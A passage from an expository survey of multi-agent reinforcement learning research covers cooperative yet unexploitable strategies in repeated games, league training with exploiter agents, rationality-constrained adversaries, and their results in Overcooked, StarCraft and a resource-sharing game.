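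Being cooperative conflicts again with being hard to exploit when players can make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting, and their average score drops from 3 points a round to 2.5 until another mistake changes the pattern. A player has to forgive accidental defections to remain a partner and punish deliberate ones to remain a rival, but it can't see whether a defection was deliberate.

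Murase and Baek searched for deterministic strategies that, when mistakes are rare, both restore cooperation after a mistake and are unbeatable. They called these strategies friendly rivals. No strategy that remembers only the previous round qualifies. With a memory of two rounds, 7,639 of the 65,536 possible strategies restore cooperation and 2,144 are unbeatable, but only eight are friendly rivals. With three rounds, a supercomputer search found about 7 trillion friendly rivals among 18 billion billion strategies, roughly one in 2.6 million. So a strategy can be both cooperative and hard to exploit, but a random search would be unlikely to find one.

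One friendly rival, CAPRI, follows five rules:

- Cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
- After defecting by mistake, keep cooperating while the other player retaliates.
- If the other player breaks mutual cooperation, defect once and then return to cooperation.
- If either player cooperates after a spell of mutual defection, take the chance to restore cooperation.
- In every other situation, defect.

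Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one defects by accident. That player gets 5 points and the other gets 0. In the next round the victim retaliates while the offender cooperates, which reverses the payoffs, and then both cooperate again. Each has earned 5 points over the two rounds instead of the 6 they would have earned by cooperating. A deliberate defector would fare no better, so CAPRI can restore cooperation after a mistake without making defection profitable. CAPRI needs three rounds of memory because, with only two, an opponent could use the same recovery steps to exploit it repeatedly.

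Murase and Baek observe that a friendly rival can publish its strategy without risk, since no opponent can outscore it, even one that knows its rules. This is close to the frozen-agent test, in which an exploiter can study the agent without a time limit. An exploiter training against CAPRI could earn no more in the long run than it would by cooperating.

When Murase and Baek paired CAPRI with randomly generated strategies that also remembered three rounds, it earned strictly more than its partner in most cases. They count this as a strength, but it results from the fifth rule, which is to defect in response to unfamiliar behaviour. CAPRI could therefore also defect against a cooperative partner that recovers from mistakes in a different way.

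CAPRI also takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. After an accidental defection, it cooperates once, which gives its partner a chance to retaliate. If the partner doesn't, CAPRI defects from then on, even if the partner later makes a single mistake. Murase and Baek chose this behaviour because unconditional cooperators do as well as conditional ones when everyone cooperates, so they can spread by chance, after which defectors can move in. Exploiting them keeps their numbers down. Developers who want an agent to treat trusting partners well would have to replace this protection with another.

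### Adapting without rewarding bullies

Fixed rules such as CAPRI's suit a game with two moves. In a richer game, an agent usually has to learn how its partner behaves, and the partner can exploit that learning. In Chicken, for example, an agent that adapts to a partner who never yields will learn to yield, so the partner gains by refusing to adapt. DiGiovanni and Tewari call such partners bullies. Their algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), adapts to many kinds of partner but is designed so that bullying doesn't benefit the partner.

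LAFF defines a fair outcome as one that makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values as large as possible. In Chicken, taking turns achieves this. LAFF then works through a sequence of strategies and moves on when one earns too little:

1. It learns a best response to the partner. If its own average stays below the fair level, it stops adapting and enforces the fair outcome.
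2. It tries to lead, at first by insisting on the deal that is best for itself and that a self-interested partner would still accept.
3. If that fails, it returns to learning with a lower target and then insists on the fair outcome.
4. As a last resort, it plays for its security value, but it enforces the fair outcome if the partner profits from this.

LAFF enforces an outcome by punishing any departure from it for just long enough to make departing unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 2 points over mutual cooperation, then loses 2 points in each round of punishment. One round only cancels the gain, so it takes two to make defection a net loss.

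DiGiovanni and Tewari prove two results about LAFF in long games. First, its average reward approaches the target they set for each of several broad classes of partner. Second, where a fair outcome is enforceable, a partner that holds LAFF clearly below the fair level cannot average more than its own fair share in the long run. They also ran a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games. The table shows results for three of the algorithms, averaged over both seats. Q-learning is a standard learner that adapts to whatever its partner does, Bully sticks to the deal that is best for itself, and the third is a forgiving version of tit-for-tat.

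| Algorithm | Own reward against Bully | Bully's reward | Own reward with forgiving tit-for-tat | That partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| LAFF | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Of the three agents matched against Bully, LAFF held it to the lowest reward but also earned the least itself. An exploiter that could choose its victims would pick the Q-learner. But an agent already facing a bully would earn more by giving in, so a developer who looked only at the agent's own reward in each match would train it to give in, and the deterrent would be lost.

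The forgiving partner also did worse with LAFF than with a copy of itself, perhaps because LAFF tries to get the best deal for itself before it settles for a fair one. Two copies of LAFF got rewards of 0.77 and 0.74, while two Bullies got 0.48 and 0.44. If everyone else used LAFF, a player would not have got a higher reward by switching from LAFF to another algorithm in the tournament. Neither player would have gained by switching when Bully led and Q-learning followed either, so the tournament had an unfair equilibrium as well as a fair one.

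The guarantees depend on restrictive assumptions, including that both players know all the payoffs. In three of the 11 games, LAFF's shortfall kept growing against some partners that were not exploiting it, even over 200,000 rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari also warn that a fixed standard of fairness may stop LAFF from cooperating with agents that follow a different but reasonable standard, which matters most in bargaining.

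### No learner can cooperate with every partner

LAFF's guarantees cover particular classes of partner, and no algorithm could cover every possible partner. DiGiovanni and Tewari cite a simple example from the prisoner's dilemma. A learner faces either an unconditional cooperator or a partner that cooperates until the learner defects and then defects forever (grim trigger). The two behave identically until the learner defects. Over 100 rounds, a learner that defects immediately to find out which partner it has can earn 500 points from the unconditional cooperator but only 104 from grim trigger. A learner that always cooperates earns 300 from either. Both approaches fall about 200 points short of the best possible score against one of the partners.

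This example shows that no learner can always find the most profitable response, but a learner that always cooperated would still cooperate successfully with both partners. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove a stronger result in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. For any learning algorithm, there is an adaptive partner with which it fails to cooperate reliably, even though that partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. Their argument uses coordination games, in which players have to settle on matching actions. A learner that eventually stops exploring may do so before it finds the behaviour its partner responds to, while one that never stops will keep deviating in ways that end cooperation with an unforgiving partner.

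The result is weaker in practice than in theory. The proof constructs the awkward partner against a known learner, and some of these partners use strategies that no computer could carry out. Ordinary partners are unlikely to behave this way. But an exploiter in a league also trains against a known agent, and it could become an awkward partner even if it isn't trained to harm others. No league can make an agent cooperate with everyone, so developers have to decide which partners it should cooperate with.

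Liu and colleagues have since proved that low regret, on their measure, is impossible in general against opponents with perfect memories, because one early move can change everything that follows. It is possible if the influence of old events fades exponentially, so that two histories with the same recent rounds lead to nearly the same behaviour. Limiting memory to a few rounds is not enough, because players can carry old information forward in their own actions. For example, a player can carry out grim trigger by remembering only the last round and defecting if either side defected in it, so that each defection causes the next. Partners whose grudges fade give a learner a chance to recover from its mistakes, so they are probably the most useful benign partners to include in a league.

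### A league in ten rounds

A small calculation shows how the mix of partners affects which strategy a league rewards. Suppose the main agent plays ten-round matches with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A share p of its matches is against exploiters and the rest are against benign partners. The agent plays either tit-for-tat or always defect, and is rewarded only for its own points.

The exploiters are of two kinds. A scripted exploiter always defects. A best-responding exploiter knows the main agent's strategy and the number of rounds, and maximises its own score. Against tit-for-tat, it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, which gives it 32 points and leaves tit-for-tat with 27. Against always defect, it can only defect, and both players get 10. The main agent's scores are:

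| Main agent | With tit-for-tat | With always cooperate | Against a scripted exploiter | Against a best-responding exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 27 |
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

If the benign partners play tit-for-tat and the exploiters are scripted, tit-for-tat averages 30(1 − p) + 9p, or 30 − 21p. Always defect averages 14 − 4p. The two are equal when p = 16/17. The other three combinations work the same way:

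| Benign partners | Exploiters | Tit-for-tat's average | Always defect's average | Tit-for-tat is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Scripted | 30 − 21p | 14 − 4p | p is below 16/17 (94%) |
| Tit-for-tat | Best-responding | 30 − 3p | 14 − 4p | Always |
| Always cooperate | Scripted | 30 − 21p | 50 − 40p | Never |
| Always cooperate | Best-responding | 30 − 3p | 50 − 40p | p is above 20/37 (54%) |

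The choice of benign partners matters more than the number of exploiters in most of this range. Unconditional cooperators make defection attractive, because anyone who defects against them scores 50 points. A developer who filled a league with them to preserve cooperation would instead train the agent to exploit its partners. Partners that retaliate make cooperation more rewarding than defection. When the league consists of unconditional cooperators and best-responding exploiters, adding exploiters helps tit-for-tat, because the exploiters are the only opponents that punish defection.

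Rewarding the agent for the benign partner's points as well as its own would remove the incentive to exploit that partner, because always defect and always cooperate make 50 points together, while tit-for-tat and always cooperate make 60. But developers should not count an exploiter's points this way. Against a scripted exploiter, always cooperate produces a joint total of 50 and tit-for-tat only 23, so rewarding the joint total would teach the agent to let itself be exploited.

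Suppose the main agent cannot remember or react to past moves and has to choose between always cooperating and always defecting. Among tit-for-tat partners and scripted exploiters, cooperating then scores higher only while p is below 8/13, or about 62%, compared with 94% for an agent that can retaliate. Replacing the scripted exploiters with best-responding ones does not raise the 62% threshold, because the best response to an agent that always cooperates is to defect in every round.

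AlphaStar's matchmaking would make the exploiters' behaviour matter even more, because it shifts the focus of training from an agent's average result towards its worst. With scripted exploiters, the worst result is 9 for tit-for-tat and 10 for always defect. With best-responding exploiters, it is 27 for tit-for-tat and still 10 for always defect. An agent trained only to improve its worst result would therefore defect in a league of scripted exploiters and cooperate conditionally in a league of best-responding ones, whoever the benign partners were.

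These figures compare only a few strategies. An agent that played tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defected in the last would earn 32 points with a tit-for-tat partner and still get 9 from a scripted exploiter, so it would outscore plain tit-for-tat in the first row for any p below 1. Its partners could then learn to defect in round nine, and defection could spread to earlier rounds in the same way. Hiding the number of rounds, as Axelrod did, prevents this backward spread. The calculation also assumes that the main agent can choose among finished strategies, while a real learner would have to discover tit-for-tat by trial and error.

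### What exploiters are rewarded for

An exploiter that minimised the main agent's score would defect in all ten rounds, like the scripted one, and the 16/17 threshold would apply again. Developers choose the exploiters' objective when they design the league and could easily carry over the wrong one from competitive games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the closest equivalent to a reward for winning is a reward for the exploiter's lead over the main agent. Against tit-for-tat, an exploiter that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last finishes 32–27, while one that defects throughout finishes 14–9. Both lead by 5 points, so this reward doesn't favour the first strategy, even though it earns the exploiter 18 more points.

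Ranking agents by wins would distort the whole league in the same way. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection, while always defect is never outscored. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments because he ranked strategies by total points. If he had counted match wins, it would have finished at or near the bottom. Using AlphaStar's win-rate rules in a mixed-motive game would favour agents that accept a loss to impose a larger one on another agent, which biologists call spite.

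Whether spite pays depends on the size of the group. Suppose an action costs an agent c points and costs one other player d points, in a population of N. The agent's lead over the average of the others changes by

d/(N − 1) − c.

Suppose an agent takes an action that lowers its own payoff by c and one other player's by d. With two players, this improves the agent's relative position whenever d is larger than c. With 50 players, d has to be more than 49 times c, because the harm to one player is averaged over the 49 others. Adding even one player can erase a defector's advantage. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a defector beats a single tit-for-tat player 14–9. If a second tit-for-tat player joins and everyone plays everyone, the defector still averages 14 points per match, but the other two average 19.5 because they cooperate with each other.

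Simulations by Murase and Baek fit this pattern. Players tended to copy those who scored more, and their strategies could react only to the opponent's last move. Rivals were more common when the population was small, cooperation brought little benefit or mistakes were frequent, and partners were more common otherwise. Extortionate strategies, which win or draw every pairwise match, have done poorly in evolving populations.

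A league's main agent doesn't usually evolve by imitation, however. If it trains on its own points, it gains nothing from other agents' losses, so a small league doesn't create pressure towards spite by itself. The pressure arises when developers select agents by rank or reward them for their lead over others. Even then, agents can succeed without spite. Murase and Baek prove that in a population of friendly rivals, whatever its size, no newcomer has a better chance of taking over than luck alone would give it. When they added CAPRI to their simulations, it became the most common strategy under almost all the conditions they tried, although its competitors remembered only one move.

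## Experiments where all agents share one goal

When all agents share one reward, an adversary that minimises the main agent's score does best by ruining the task. In a cooking game, for example, it can stand in front of the plates so that nobody can serve a dish, whatever the main agent learns.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues use the term "self-sabotage" for cases where an agent's training objective leads it to act against its own interests in the underlying game.

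### A game with a ruinous move

Lauffer and colleagues use a game to illustrate the problem. Each player makes one move, and both get the same payoff. In the version below, the main agent chooses the row and the adversary chooses the column.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the main agent's payoff always plays E. The main agent then gets −1 from both A and B, so it has no reason to prefer either.

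Now suppose the adversary cannot play E. If the main agent always plays A, the adversary plays D and the payoff is 0. Playing B more often raises the payoff until the adversary switches to C. If the main agent plays A with probability p, it averages p against C and 1 − p against D. The adversary picks whichever is lower, so the main agent does best at p = 1/2, where it averages 0.5 against either move. This even mixture is the only equilibrium that Lauffer and colleagues find for their game.

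The mixing agent scores only 0.5 with a partner that always plays C, while an agent that always plays A scores 1 with that partner. In a longer game, an agent could reduce this loss by watching its partner and adapting.

### Requiring a rational adversary

Moves D and E both hurt a main agent that plays A, but D would be the best choice with a partner that played B. E is never the best choice, whatever the partner does. Lauffer and colleagues build their remedy on this difference. An adversary may use a harmful policy only if that policy is a best response to some possible partner. They call this approach rationality-preserving policy optimisation, and its constraint is:

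maximise O(π_adv, π_main) over π_adv, subject to π_adv ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′.

Here π_adv and π_main are the two agents' policies, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. O is the adversary's objective, which in this case is to minimise the main agent's reward. The partner policy π′ can be any policy the game allows, not only the main agent's. The main agent trains on its own reward as usual.

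In zero-sum games, the constraint makes no difference. The policy that hurts the main agent most is also the adversary's best response to that agent, so it always satisfies the constraint.

### Steering the adversary through its training

Developers cannot check every possible partner to see whether an adversary's policy is a best response to one of them. Rational policy gradient, the training method that Lauffer and colleagues propose, avoids this search by giving the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns to earn as much as it can with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game. Only the manipulator has a hostile objective. It learns to play so that the adversary, by adapting to it, learns behaviour that fails with the main agent. In the small game above, if the main agent plays A, the manipulator plays B. The adversary then learns to play D, which is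 right for the manipulator but wrong for the main agent.

Let θ stand for the adversary's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy, and φ for the manipulator's. Each update has three steps:

1. Copy the adversary and train the copy with the manipulator: θ′ = θ + α₁∇θ U(θ, φ). Here U is the adversary's own expected reward, ∇θ is the direction of change in θ that raises it fastest, and α₁ sets the size of the step. The method can repeat this step several times to look further ahead.
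2. Pair the trained copy with the main agent and adjust the manipulator: φ ← φ + α₂∇φ O(θ′, π_main). The manipulator doesn't take part in this game, but θ′ depends on φ through the first step. The calculation traces how a change in the manipulator would have changed what the copy learned.
3. Train the real adversary with the adjusted manipulator: θ ← θ + α₃∇θ U(θ, φ).

Influencing another agent's learning in this way is known as opponent shaping. Once training ends, the developers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

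An adversary trained only with its manipulator might do badly with the main agent only because the situation is unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add some training with the agents it will face, at a weight of 0.1 or 0.15 in their larger experiments. With too much of this training, the manipulator loses its influence.

The method is not guaranteed to reach a truly rational policy, so the constraint holds only approximately in practice. Adding manipulators also made one of the training methods about three times slower, and the second step needs large amounts of data because its estimates are noisy.

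### Kitchens and coins

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together and earn 20 points for each dish they deliver. In a small kitchen called Cramped Room, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 points with a copy of itself. When they froze this agent and trained a rational adversary against it, the score fell to 4.6. The frozen agent had learned to move clockwise and relied on its partner doing the same. The adversary moved counterclockwise, and each cook waited for the other to get out of the way. A main agent can learn from such a partner, because stepping aside would solve the problem.

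Adversarial diversity trains agents to score well with themselves and badly with each other, in the hope that they will develop different ways of playing. In the same kitchen, its agents scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other, but the low score came from sabotage rather than different ways of cooking. When the agents met an unfamiliar partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser. CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent this behaviour, produced agents that scored 220 with themselves and 2 with each other. With the rationality constraint, both scores were 240. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has little room for genuinely different strategies. The clockwise agent failed so badly because it was frozen and could not learn to step aside.

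They also paired agents from separate training runs. In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass ingredients to the other over a counter. Two groups of self-play agents that differed only in how much training encouraged random actions could not work together at all. Agents trained with the constraint did almost perfectly with every partner when they received the ingredients.

In STORM, the second main test, players collect red and green coins. When the players meet, the game draws one coin from each player's collection and gives both 1 point if the colours match. Lauffer and colleagues used a version in which the players could not see each other's position, so they could not react to each other's movements. Some adversaries minimised the main agent's score, and others maximised its regret, which is the gap between its score and what another agent earned with the same adversary.

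| How the main agent trained | Score in training | Against an ordinary adversary | Against a rational adversary | Against a rational adversary that maximises regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with the constraint | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret-based training with the constraint | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
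| Adversarial diversity with the constraint | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The ordinary adversary collected no coins and kept every agent at 0, so its results don't show which agents were robust. The constraint made adversarial training usable, and the two agents that trained under this constraint against a dedicated adversary withstood both rational attacks.

The results for the other agents depend heavily on the attack. The self-play agent looks almost perfectly safe against the rational adversary that minimised the score, but falls to 0.16 against the one that maximised regret. The agent trained by constrained adversarial diversity likewise drops from 0.96 to 0.25. A developer who ran only the first attack would have approved both agents. The training scores also come from different partners, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.65 does not measure how much the defence reduced performance.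 Measuring that would require scores with ordinary partners, which the table does not include.

### Generating partners that stay competent

A different approach rewards the adversary for remaining a useful partner. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, alternate between generating a partner that the main agent handles badly and training the main agent to handle it better. All the old partners stay in a pool, which makes the design similar to a league. The generator looks for partners with high cooperative regret:

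regret = V(partner, its best response) − V(partner, main agent),

where V is the score that a pair earns together.

A partner trained only to maximise regret can still behave badly. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the partner chooses between two moves. The first gives both players 5 points whatever the main agent does. The second gives them 1 point if the main agent plays A and 0 if it plays B. The first move leaves no regret, because the main agent cannot do better. The second leaves some regret whenever the main agent might play B, so the partner chooses it and the pair loses at least 4 points.

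ROTATE therefore adds a reward for the score the partner could reach with its own best response, multiplied by a weight λ. The partner then gets 5λ from the first move and at most 1 + λ from the second, so it chooses the first move whenever λ is above 0.25.

A partner can also be competent at the start of a game and become useless later. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot cook that works well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The robot looks competent because a partner that always keeps its distance gets an excellent score with it, but a main agent that comes too close once cannot finish another dish. To prevent this, ROTATE measures regret and competence from situations throughout the game, including those that arise only with the main agent. The rule of Lauffer and colleagues does not exclude such partners, because a policy can be a best response to some partner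 from the start of the game and still sabotage situations that this partner never reaches.

In a five-round test game, either player could end the game at a loss of 1 point. Partners trained to maximise regret only from the start of the game were almost certain to end it in over a third of all possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never ended it.

Wang and colleagues then tested main agents with 9 to 13 competent partners per task, none of them seen in training. The tasks were a foraging game, in which two agents collect apples, and five Overcooked kitchens. The first column of results below comes from Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no adversary and takes its training partners from different runs and stages of ordinary cooperative training. In the second column, the adversary's only aim was to minimise the score.

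| Task | No adversary | Adversary that minimises the score | ROTATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of apples collected) | 77.9 | 19.0 | 89.5 |
| Cramped Room | 129.0 | 107.9 | 175.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 181.6 | 258.6 | 251.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 72.1 | 64.6 | 83.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 78.3 | 77.9 | 115.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 83.1 | 36.3 | 107.0 |

Training against the unrestricted adversary was most harmful where the agents depended on each other, in foraging and Forced Coordination. It worked best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. Agents that had learned not to rely on a partner did well there, although cooperation could have raised the score further.

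ROTATE outperformed training without an adversary in all six tasks. Its lead over the strongest competing method was sometimes small, as in Forced Coordination, where it scored 107.0 to CoMeDi's 103.5. The main agent also remained weak with some partners, earning only 34% of the estimated best score with its worst partner in Cramped Room.

The partners' competence also matters, but the best weight to place on it varied by task. Moderate weights produced the best main agents in Counter Circuit, while higher weights worked best in foraging, so developers would have to tune the weight for each task.

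Unlike AlphaStar, ROTATE draws all old training partners equally often instead of favouring the hardest. Two partners can have habits that no single policy fits, as when one always takes the left object, the other always takes the right, and the main agent has to choose at the same moment. Wang and colleagues warn that a main agent trained mostly with such partners might stop improving. When they removed the pool of old partners, results got worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

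*JaxAHT* (2026), a later benchmark from the same university, compared ROTATE with other methods under equal computing budgets and found that no method was consistently best. It also found that training a best response from scratch often underestimates the highest score possible with a given partner. ROTATE trains its best responses this way, so it may miss some of the main agent's weaknesses, though Wang and colleagues found no systematic error in their own check.

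### Searching a model of cooperative play

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues limit the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce. They recorded 100,000 games between simulated cooperative agents and trained the model on those games. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner with a particular style of play. They then froze the model, so the adversary can choose only the 16 numbers and can search only among styles that resemble cooperative play.

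Even with the frozen model, an adversary trained to minimise the main agent's score kept returning to weak partners, including one that stood still in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues got better results by rewarding regret, which they measured as the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the main agent. A partner that stands still also scores nothing with its copy, so the adversary gets no reward for choosing it. With this reward, the adversary moved on to a new style of play once the main agent had adapted to the previous one.

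In a test of the finished agents, 40 people each played six rounds with six different agents. The most useful comparison is with GAMMA, an earlier method that randomly draws partners from the same kind of model. In a complex kitchen with two possible recipes, adversarial search raised the score with human partners by 38% over GAMMA. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the difference was not significant, perhaps because both methods were close to the best possible score. Adding an adversary therefore did not measurably lower scores with ordinary partners in either kitchen.

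This is the only experiment in the group with live human partners. However, its safeguard would be a weakness against partners that cheat, because a model trained only on cooperative games has no examples of cheating to reproduce. Chaudhary and colleagues note that the method depends heavily on having enough training data.

### Attackers with a limited number of moves

In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (2023), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues limit how often an attacker can sabotage a team. Their method, ROMANCE, trains teams of StarCraft units to fight the game's built-in opponent. The attacker can take over a unit's action between four and eight times per battle, depending on the map, and each time forces the action that the unit rates lowest. With this limit, the rest of the team can usually still win, so it can learn from the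 battle.

ROMANCE keeps an archive of attackers. In each round, it selects some of the most damaging ones, trains them further against the current team and then trains the team against them. A new attacker enters the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, the method keeps one of the two at random.

The table compares the percentage of battles won by ordinary teams, teams trained with ROMANCE and teams trained against a single attacker.

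| Map | Ordinary team, no attack | ROMANCE, no attack | Single attacker, no attack | Ordinary team, attacked | ROMANCE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 92.8 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 26.7 | 81.6 |
| 3m | 97.9 | 96.0 | 86.0 | 20.7 | 89.7 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 98.3 | 97.8 | 80.6 | 30.9 | 90.5 |
| 8m | 98.2 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 42.7 | 86.2 |
| MMM | 95.8 | 97.1 | 89.3 | 37.9 | 84.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 88.8 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 35.2 | 66.5 |

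Without attacks, ordinary teams won 95% of battles on average and ROMANCE teams won 96%. The difference was statistically significant on only two maps; ROMANCE teams did better on one and ordinary teams on the other. Teams trained against a single attacker won 87%, although their results varied widely between runs. As in competitive games, training against a single adversary seems to harm ordinary play more than training against a varied population does.

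Teams trained with ROMANCE won an average of 83% of battles under attack, compared with 32% for ordinary teams. The attackers came from separate runs of the same method, so the teams had not met them before. But Yuan and colleagues did not train these attackers against the finished teams, so the test was easier than facing a new exploiter would be. ROMANCE also protected teams less as the number of attacks grew. On the map 2s3z, a team trained with eight attacks per battle won 82% of battles with eight attacks. With 14 attacks it won 42%, compared with 3% for an ordinary team.

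ROMANCE is still a common baseline for newer defences, including those in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### When a partner can profit from cheating

No partner in these kitchens, coin games or battles could earn more by cheating. Some partners had unfamiliar habits and others lost control of their actions, but the main agent never had to decide whether to stop cooperating. It always did best by adapting to its partner.

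That lesson is dangerous when agents' interests conflict, because an agent with zero cooperative regret plays a best response to every partner. In Chicken, it would give in to bullies, as the Q-learner did in DiGiovanni and Tewari's tournament.

Lauffer and colleagues also tried their constraint in a few small games where the players' interests partly conflicted. In one, the players could settle on either of two deals, each worth 3 points to one player and 2 to the other, or ruin the game and lose 1 point each. Ordinary adversaries ruined the game. With the constraint, adversarial training ended in an even mixture of the two deals, and regret-based training settled on one of them.

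In Chicken, however, the constraint changed nothing. Both players got 0 points if they both yielded and lost 10 each if they both insisted. If only one insisted, that player gained 1 point and the other lost 1. The adversary always insisted, and the main agent learned to yield and lost a point. The constraint allows the adversary to do this because insisting is a best response to a partner that yields.

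The constraint would also allow exploiters that always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is a best response to a partner that always cooperates. A league built on this constraint could fill with such exploiters, like the scripted ones in the ten-round example, and teach the main agent to defect. Developers would need a stricter constraint, under which each exploiter plays a best response to the main agent itself.

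## A league tested on agents that share a resource fairly

Savcı's study of fair sharing is the most direct test yet of whether exploiters can protect cooperative agents, because the agents train in a league and their partners can profit from cheating. It also measures how much worse the protected agents do when nobody cheats.

### Claiming and yielding

Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, one unit of a resource becomes available, and every agent either claims it or yields. If only one agent claims it, that agent gets the whole unit. If two or more claim it, a fraction c of the unit is wasted and the claimers split the remaining 1 − c equally. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has collected the least. Savcı ran the game with c set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

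A team without free-riders only has to keep yielding. The units then go to its members in turn, and each finishes with 16 or 17. But a free-rider that joins such a team can claim at every step and collect all 100 units. The others could play defensively by always claiming too, which would give all six agents equal shares. With c at 0.9, however, the six would collect only 10 units between them and waste 90.

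### Why it pays to contest a free-rider

Suppose one free-rider claims while the others yield. The free-rider gets 1 unit and the worst-off cooperator gets 0. If that cooperator also claims, each gets (1 − c)/2, so the cooperator gains by contesting whenever c is below 1. When c is 0.3, the cooperator gains 0.35 units and the free-rider loses 0.65. When c is 0.9, the cooperator gains only 0.05 and the free-rider loses 0.95. When c is 1, contesting destroys the unit and the cooperator gets nothing either way.

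If k cooperators contest together, the free-rider keeps (1 − c)/(k + 1) units. With c at 0.5, one contester leaves it 0.25 units and five leave it 0.08. Under these rules, a step with six claimers wastes no more than a step with two, although Savcı warns against contesting too much. The avoidable waste comes from steps on which several cooperators claim and no free-rider does.

This argument covers a single step. Over a whole game, the cooperators have to infer how many free-riders they face, if any. Everyone chooses at the same time, so they also have to predict the next claim from past behaviour.

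### How the league worked

The cooperators all use one policy, a neural network that Savcı calls CAN. For each agent in the game, the network receives the amount the agent has collected so far, how far that amount is from the team's average and from the worst-off member's amount, whether the agent is the worst-off, how often it has claimed and how much time has passed. An attention layer learns how much weight to give each agent and combines this information, and the network then decides whether to claim.

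The training reward is the cooperators' average takings minus their standard deviation, a measure of how unequal the takings are. Suppose four cooperators have 2 units each and the fifth has 1. The average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the reward is 1.4. If the fifth contests a free-rider with c at 0.5, it gains 0.25 units, and the reward rises to 1.55. The reward excludes the free-rider's takings, so the team has no incentive to increase them.

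Savcı ran six rounds of PSRO, the pool-building method from competitive games. In each round, the cooperators trained for 1,200 updates and a new exploiter, rewarded for what it took for itself, trained for 1,000.

Each game had 0, 1 or 2 free-riders, with equal probability, so in about a third of the games nobody cheated and contesting could only waste the resource. These games serve as the benign matches that a cooperative league needs.

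### Against a newly trained exploiter

Savcı tested the finished cooperators by training a new exploiter against them for 1,500 updates and measuring its *free-ride factor*. This is the exploiter's share of everything the agents collected, divided by its fair share of one sixth. A factor of 1 is fair, and 6 means a lone free-rider took everything. For a group of free-riders, the factor is their combined share divided by their combined fair share.

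For comparison, another team with the same kind of network trained only against a fixed adversary that claimed at every step.

| Waste c | Free-ride factor after league training | Free-ride factor after training against the fixed adversary | Resource delivered by the league-trained team with the exploiter present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.90 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.03 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 2.06 | 83% |
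| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.24 | 96% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two teams do not overlap at any level of waste. When nobody cheated, the league-trained team delivered between 97% and 100% of the resource. It had become harder to exploit but had not started claiming constantly.

The exploiter took about 19 to 21 units, estimated by multiplying its average share by the average amount delivered. Perfectly fair sharing would have given it 16.7, so it still gained a little from free-riding. Each cooperator was left with about 12 to 15 units.

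The exploiter had also changed its behaviour. In tests with c at 0.5 and 0.9, it claimed almost nothing for the first 75 steps and then claimed on about 65% of the last 25 steps. By then the cooperators had little time left to punish it, just as tit-for-tat cannot punish a defection in the final round.

### A free-rider that ignores punishment

Savcı then tested the league-trained team against a committed exploiter, a script that claimed at every step, regardless of what the others did. For the worse of the two attacks in each training run, the free-ride factor was 1.28 with c at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.5, 2.29 at 0.7 and 3.93 at 0.9.

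Savcı concludes that the league produced deterrence, not immunity. A learning exploiter learns that its claims provoke contests and cuts back on them. The script never cuts back, so the cooperators have to keep contesting, and each contest earns them less as c rises.

The free-ride factor can make this attack look more profitable than it is, because it measures the script's share of only the units that weren't wasted. Suppose c is 0.9, the script claims 100 times and all five cooperators contest 88 of those claims. The script gets 12 units from the uncontested steps and about 1.5 from the rest. The cooperators get about 1.5 units each, and 79 units are wasted. The free-ride factor is 3.9, close to the measured average, but the script has only 13.5 units, fewer than it would get by sharing fairly.

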